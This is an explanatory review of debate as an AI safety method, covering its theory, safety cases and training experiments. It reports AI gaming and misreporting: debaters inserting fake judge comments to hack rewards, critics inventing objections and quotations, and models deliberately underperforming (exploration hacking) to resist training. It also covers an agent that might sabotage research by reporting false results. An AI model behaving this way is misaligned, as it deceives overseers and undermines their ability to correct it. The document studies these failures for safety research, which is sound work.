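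Buzaglo and colleagues use the fact that most possible statements are worthless. They suppose that some unknown set of *r* strategies always earns more than all the others, whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm finds strategies in this set and achieves a *swap regret* of about √(*T r*³ log *r*), which does not depend on *N*. Low swap regret means the player would have gained little by replacing each strategy it used with a fixed alternative. If all players achieve it, their play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium but which players can reach efficiently even outside zero-sum games.

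Reaching low regret still takes many rounds. With 100 useful strategies and a constant of 1, an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 460 million rounds. Finding the useful set also doesn't establish whether debaters are honest. In the paper's motivating example, the set contains grammatical and relevant statements, which would include both true statements and fluent lies.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

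Lechner and colleagues, whose debaters must learn what the judge accepts, also find that debaters with opposed objectives can fail to learn even when the judge's verdicts are all correct. A Proposer states and defends an answer, and a Responder tries to refute it. The usual objective counts the debates each side loses.

This objective can leave the Responder with no reason to refute anything. If the Proposer might always be right and have an irrefutable argument, the Responder might lose every round whatever it does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so a Responder that always agrees with the Proposer counts as optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the same question is repeated and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The first proves the true answer, and the second makes the verdict depend on the Responder's reply. The Proposer keeps its answer and argument until it loses.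 One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer then wins every round and never changes its answer.

A better objective ignores losses that the Responder could not have avoided. Lechner and colleagues define the Responder's regret as the number of rounds it lost, minus the rounds in which the Proposer had the right answer and an irrefutable argument. The Proposer's regret is the number of rounds it lost. The two regrets add up to at least the number of wrong answers, because whenever the answer is wrong, one side has lost a round it could have won. With this objective, the Proposer in the example makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If each side's regret is 1 per cent of all rounds, at most 2 per cent of the answers are wrong.

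Opposed debaters can fail even with this objective. In a second example, the answer to every ordinary question is no, but the Proposer must guess which of two arguments will survive a challenge. On one special question, the judge gives the right verdict whatever the debaters say. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on the special question reveals its answer. An opposed Proposer may have to lose half of all rounds on ordinary questions, and no strategy can guarantee fewer losses. A Proposer that ignores the verdicts and always guesses the answer to the special question at random has the same worst case, so it also counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, this Proposer will be wrong half the time indefinitely.

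This shows a weakness in the worst-case standard more than in opposition itself. A Proposer that remembers the verdict meets the same standard and makes at most one mistake. Real training rewards average performance on the questions that come up, so it would normally favour the Proposer that remembers. Still, the result shows that two debaters can each do as well as possible by a reasonable measure while learning nothing about the answer.

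### Measuring the distance to an equilibrium

A developer who can't prove that training converges might try to measure how close it came to an equilibrium. The standard measure in zero-sum games is *exploitability*, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response while the other stays fixed. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In matching pennies, it equals 2|*x* − ½| + 2|*y* − ½|, so it is 0.20 at the start of the table and 0.27 after one circle. Both players earn about zero at each of these points, so a developer who looked only at their rewards would not see that they are moving away from the equilibrium.

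Calculating exploitability requires the exact best response, which nobody can find for a debate. A developer can instead freeze one debater and train a new opponent against it. Suppose Alice wins half of her debates against the current Bob, and a newly trained Bob reduces this to 45 per cent. If a win is worth 1, exploitability is at least 0.05. It could be much higher, because a better Bob might reduce her wins to 10 per cent. A trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound, much as a search for profitable lies underestimates regret in auctions learned by neural networks.

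A safety argument needs an upper bound on what any relevant opponent could achieve, but this measurement gives only a lower bound. A high result proves that the models are not at an equilibrium, but a low one may only mean that the new opponent was weak. When Alice uses an obfuscated argument, every opponent that a developer can feasibly train may fail to find the flaw. The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty, because software can sometimes play Bob with a proven minimum chance of catching a lie. The developer then needs to check only Alice's optimization, though detecting small shortfalls would still take very many debates, as with the payoff threshold in prover-estimator debate.

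### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
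2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The theorems about debate address the second claim, and they apply only if the first is true. To support the third claim, the developer would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions during deployment and regularly retrain the agent, so the problem of reaching an equilibrium continues after release. For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They therefore confine the agent to an offline datacentre that the developer resets after, say, 12 hours, so that a few errors can't add up to a disaster.

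The first claim has the weakest support. A mathematical proof could show that efficient models exist at an equilibrium. Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look reasonable, would suggest that the models have reached a local equilibrium. The sketch has only weak evidence that this equilibrium would also be global, which is that computers can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck somewhere worse. This is a practical concern, since accuracy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* levelled off below what training on the true answers achieved, and the paper could not explain why.

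### Evidence that models aren't forgoing reward

Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle would be *exploration hacking*, though they call this mostly a hunch. A model does this when it deliberately avoids some behaviour that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might know a counterargument that exposes a false claim but never use it, and the reward would still level off as it does at an equilibrium. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that exploration hacking can cause harm even if every strategy that earns the maximum reward is safe.

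The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models are not missing much reward by leaving strategies untried. This guarantee concerns only how much reward is available and how much the model earns, so the developer would not need to define or detect scheming. Its value also depends on the quality of the reward, because if the judge favours false claims, a model that explores more thoroughly will find more ways to mislead.

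Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, but UK AISI lists several ideas. One is to sample many answers from a trusted model and compare the reward of the best one with the average reward of the model in training. If the best of 64 answers averages 0.7 and the model in training averages 0.6, the model in training falls at least 0.1 short of the reward it could get. Another idea is to train a separate model to predict how much further exploration would increase the reward. The first method gives only a lower bound on the shortfall, because the trusted model may not find the best strategies either, and it becomes less useful as the model in training becomes more capable than the trusted one.

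Buhl et al. and UK AISI also propose training one debater further while holding the other fixed. If Alice is held fixed and her reward doesn't fall much as Bob improves, that is evidence that she was not holding back. In effect, this measures one of the two gains that make up exploitability, so it can miss weaknesses in the debater being trained. In matching pennies, for example, if the matcher plays heads 60 per cent of the time and the opponent 50 per cent, further training of the matcher gains nothing, while further training of the opponent gains 0.2. A developer should therefore run the test in both directions.

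The test also assumes that the debater in training tries to win. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, Bob may avoid the same arguments that Alice avoids, and her reward will then stay high even if those arguments would beat her. Training a separate, trusted model against Alice would reduce this risk if that model is capable enough to find her weaknesses.

Experiments in 2026 began to test whether the concern is realistic. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to underperform deliberately can resist reinforcement learning on chosen tasks. Monitoring could detect these models, and training on examples of good work quickly restored their abilities. Because the researchers built the models to behave this way, the results show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would arise by itself.

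Also in 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied whether training in a debate setting removes deliberate underperformance. Weaker judges and longer debates both made this slower. Even with a perfect judge, one model was still improving when training stopped. A developer who stopped then would have had a model well short of its best reward, despite sound incentives.

In the experiments with longer debates, the models' attempts to underperform were clumsy, and judges usually penalized them. Recovery was slow mainly because improvement on ordinary questions no longer carried over to the affected topic, which made up only about 14 per cent of the training questions. When Brown and colleagues trained on equal numbers of ordinary and affected-topic questions, the models recovered equally fast on both. An exploration guarantee based on average reward could hold despite a failure like this, because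 a model can be close to its best reward overall and far from it on one topic.

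## What have experiments with debating models shown?

When a model was trained against an opponent, its answers to math problems became somewhat more accurate and it learned to fool the judge later. No experiment has yet tested whether models stay honest when the honesty margin is close to the optimization error, which is where the theory predicts problems.

Most experiments instruct existing models to debate, without training them further, and check whether a weaker judge reaches the right verdict. This measures judge error, but it can't show what models would learn to do for a reward. To test an incentive, researchers have to optimize debaters for the reward and then see how they behave.

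### Debates between prompted models

Researchers first tested debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts that short debates did not make judges more accurate on these questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let the debaters read the whole passage while the judge saw only the quotes the debaters chose. In this setting, debate beat *consultancy*, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

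Debate's advantage shrank when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge rather than exposing errors.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution with no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with solutions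 that a program could check.

The judge's performance is measured by *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approved everything would do badly at identifying wrong solutions. The table shows how much debate raised this score, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

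| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5 122B and 35B** | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash** | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5** | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| **gpt-oss 120B and 20B** | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| **Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B** | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The instructions also affected the size of the gain, which fell to 7.3 for the first pairing when the prompt was simpler.

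Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after a single criticism as after a full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

In those pairings, debate made judges approve wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. If a developer gave a reward of 1 for each approval, submitting a wrong solution instead of a correct one would reduce a model's average reward by an additional 0.07 to 0.10. But nobody had rewarded these models for fooling the judge. Training for approval would push a model toward wrong solutions that survive the criticism, and the honesty margin against those may be much smaller.

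Results also vary with the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate made human judges more accurate, as described earlier, but a single consultant did not (51 per cent before and 49 per cent after). Results for model judges were mixed, even though the debater was always Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance (p = 0.068). Evidence about human judges may therefore not apply to the models that would supply most of the rewards in training.

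### Training debaters to win

Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt that combined a specially trained judge with self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself. This did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to favour speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the model's side. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could again see only quotes from the passage.

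Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such improvement, which shows that competition can make debates more informative. However, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so one side always had to defend a wrong one. The experiment therefore can't show whether a debater would choose to be honest.

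*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) gave the debater that choice. Google DeepMind researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticizes it under a word limit that ranges from 50 to 150, and it learns from both roles. A weaker model that never changes votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers know the true answers but use them only to measure accuracy.

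For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob, and also trained her directly on the true answers. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him and 77.3 per cent with the true answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

Training with and without Bob differed more after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent, and by 60 per cent of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That stability matters because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

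One part of the experiment comes close to testing an incentive for honesty. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, then trained her for the usual reward. She obeyed at first but later ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers suspect that solving a problem was an easier way to convince the judge than defending a wrong answer. This also happened without Bob, but in that case Alice later exploited the judge. An instruction is a mild obstacle, and a tendency to deceive learned in earlier training might be harder to remove.

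The evidence for the higher peak is modest. It comes from three training runs without Bob and four with him, and the statistical analysis overstates the certainty of the result by treating several answers to the same question as independent. The problems also had final answers that a program could check, and nobody knows whether the benefit extends to tasks without such answers.

### What the critic learns

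The same reward made Bob less honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because he gets more reward when the judge rejects Alice's answer. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 90 per cent of the time if Bob confirms it and 70 per cent of the time if he invents an objection. Bob's expected reward is then 0.1 for confirming and 0.3 for objecting, so his honesty margin is −0.2.

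*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* accepts that Bob may lie, because a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer. His lies still matter if they mislead the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy. The paper also describes a concurrent experiment by another group in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

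In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob only when the judge reached the correct verdict. Even with this incentive, he improved slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that directly. Optimization may have been slow because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, changed the critic's reward instead. They trained a *verifier* to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's. A verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0 could earn the full reward even if it cited a flaw that did not exist, so its honesty margin for the criticism itself was zero.

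To create a margin between the rewards for reporting real and invented flaws, they trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If that rating is 1 for a real flaw and 0 for an invented one, the verifier gets no reward for inventing a flaw. If the meta-verifier accepts 90 per cent of real flaws and 20 per cent of invented ones, the margin is 0.7. Training with this reward raised the average rating of the verifier's criticism from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately it scored proofs. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so part of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to write criticism that the meta-verifier rates highly.

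Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The reward weighted the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24, and the self-assessment had to match the verifier's score and satisfy the meta-verifier.

The honesty margin follows from these weights. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a model that admits the failure and explains it well earns 0.24, while one that claims full marks earns nothing. If the verifier gives it 0.5, admitting this earns 0.62 and claiming full marks earns at most 0.50. If self-assessments of proofs that score 0 earn on average 0.024 less than they could, at most 10 per cent of them can be claims of full marks, because each such claim loses 0.24.

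On competition problems that it did not fully solve, the trained model typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report how often it made false claims at different stages of training, so their results can't be compared with this bound. The margin also refers to the verifier's score, so when the verifier misses a flaw, falsely claiming that the proof is correct earns a higher reward than admitting the flaw.

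This method is related to debate, but the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with an expert's score rather than for defeating an opponent. It therefore needs some expert judgments at the start, although an automatic procedure replaced them in the last two rounds of training. The procedure generated many criticisms of each new proof and kept those that most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies on experts more directly. Its meta-verifier compares each criticism with an expert's annotation and does not grade the proof itself.

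### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train models to debate under the protocol with the most detailed guarantee against obfuscated arguments. They used questions from QuALITY, starting with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later trying models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each debate began with the claim that a given answer was correct, and larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the subclaims.

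The estimator trained on the Brier score after every batch of debates. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, so the prover received only about 20 updates in a run of 100 batches.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and stayed near zero with the larger ones. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

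Guan and Hou report in their abstract that agents converge to degenerate strategies. They conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with gradient-based training, and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. However, the limitations they list suggest simpler explanations, including small models, shallow debates, noisy verdicts and no supervision of how the prover divides claims. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. They also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

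The prover hardly changed, so the experiment can't show what a strong but imperfect optimizer would do. In theory, an honest prover with stable arguments earns a positive reward on average. A prover that keeps earning less than zero therefore falls short of its best reward by more than the honesty margin, and the theorem then implies nothing about its honesty. This comparison with the theory is loose, because the experiment rewarded the estimator for calibration, while in the original protocol the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

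The result shows that writing down the right incentives isn't enough to get training started. Guan and Hou propose making the final verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and then training both models together. If the failure persisted under those conditions, the case for a structural mismatch would be much stronger.

### Varying the strength of optimization

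In 2026, Arcadia Alignment studied optimization without changing any model's weights. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and had a weaker model score every pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the best-scoring of *n* solutions and the critic used the most damaging of *m* criticisms. Raising *n* or *m* strengthens one side without changing the other, which is hard to do cleanly in reinforcement learning.

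On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

Strengthening the critic had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. It helped on five of ten programming problems, where a stronger critic was more likely to find an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting the criticism that looked best to the judge reduced accuracy. More optimization therefore helps when it finds a real flaw, but otherwise it selects criticism for how well it persuades the judge.

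In the DeepMind researchers' preliminary experiments, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of 10 or 20 samples is far weaker optimization than a full training run, and a fixed critic may be adequate until the solver learns to get around it. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect small effects.

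### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of the theory would need a known honesty margin, several strengths of optimization and a measure of honesty. No debate experiment combines all three. Arcadia Alignment varied the strength of optimization and measured accuracy, but didn't know the margin. The DeepMind researchers measured accuracy throughout training, but their margin depended on an imperfect judge and changed as Alice learned to exploit the judge. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath-V2* have a calculable margin, but Shao and colleagues did not vary it. The closest precedent is Tan and colleagues' work on confidence, described earlier, which compared several reward formulas but involved no opponent.

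A simple version could use questions that the model can already answer. A program would accept every correct answer and accept each wrong one with a fixed probability, whatever its wording. If that probability is 0.99, the honesty margin is exactly 0.01, and the researchers can raise the margin to 0.1 or 0.5 by lowering the probability to 0.9 or 0.5. They would start with a model trained to answer wrongly, because a model that already tends to answer honestly might do so whatever the margin.

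In this game the model loses reward only by lying, so its optimization error equals the share of lies times the margin. Nobody knows how much training it takes to reduce that share at each margin. The signal may be very weak, because many training methods compare several attempts at the same question. If a group contains eight lies and the margin is 0.01, the program has a 92 per cent chance of accepting all eight, in which case the model learns nothing from that group. With a margin of 0.1, the chance is 43 per cent.

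A second version could replace the program's random choice with a debate. Alice would hide one false claim among ten, or among a hundred arranged on two levels, and Bob would have to find it. If Bob guesses at random, the margins are 0.1 and 0.01, as in the first version. The researchers could train Bob too and see whether he learns to find the false claim more often than chance before Alice learns to hide it better. If the same amount of training eliminated lies at a margin of 0.1 but not at 0.01, developers would have a first estimate of the margin that a debate protocol has to provide.
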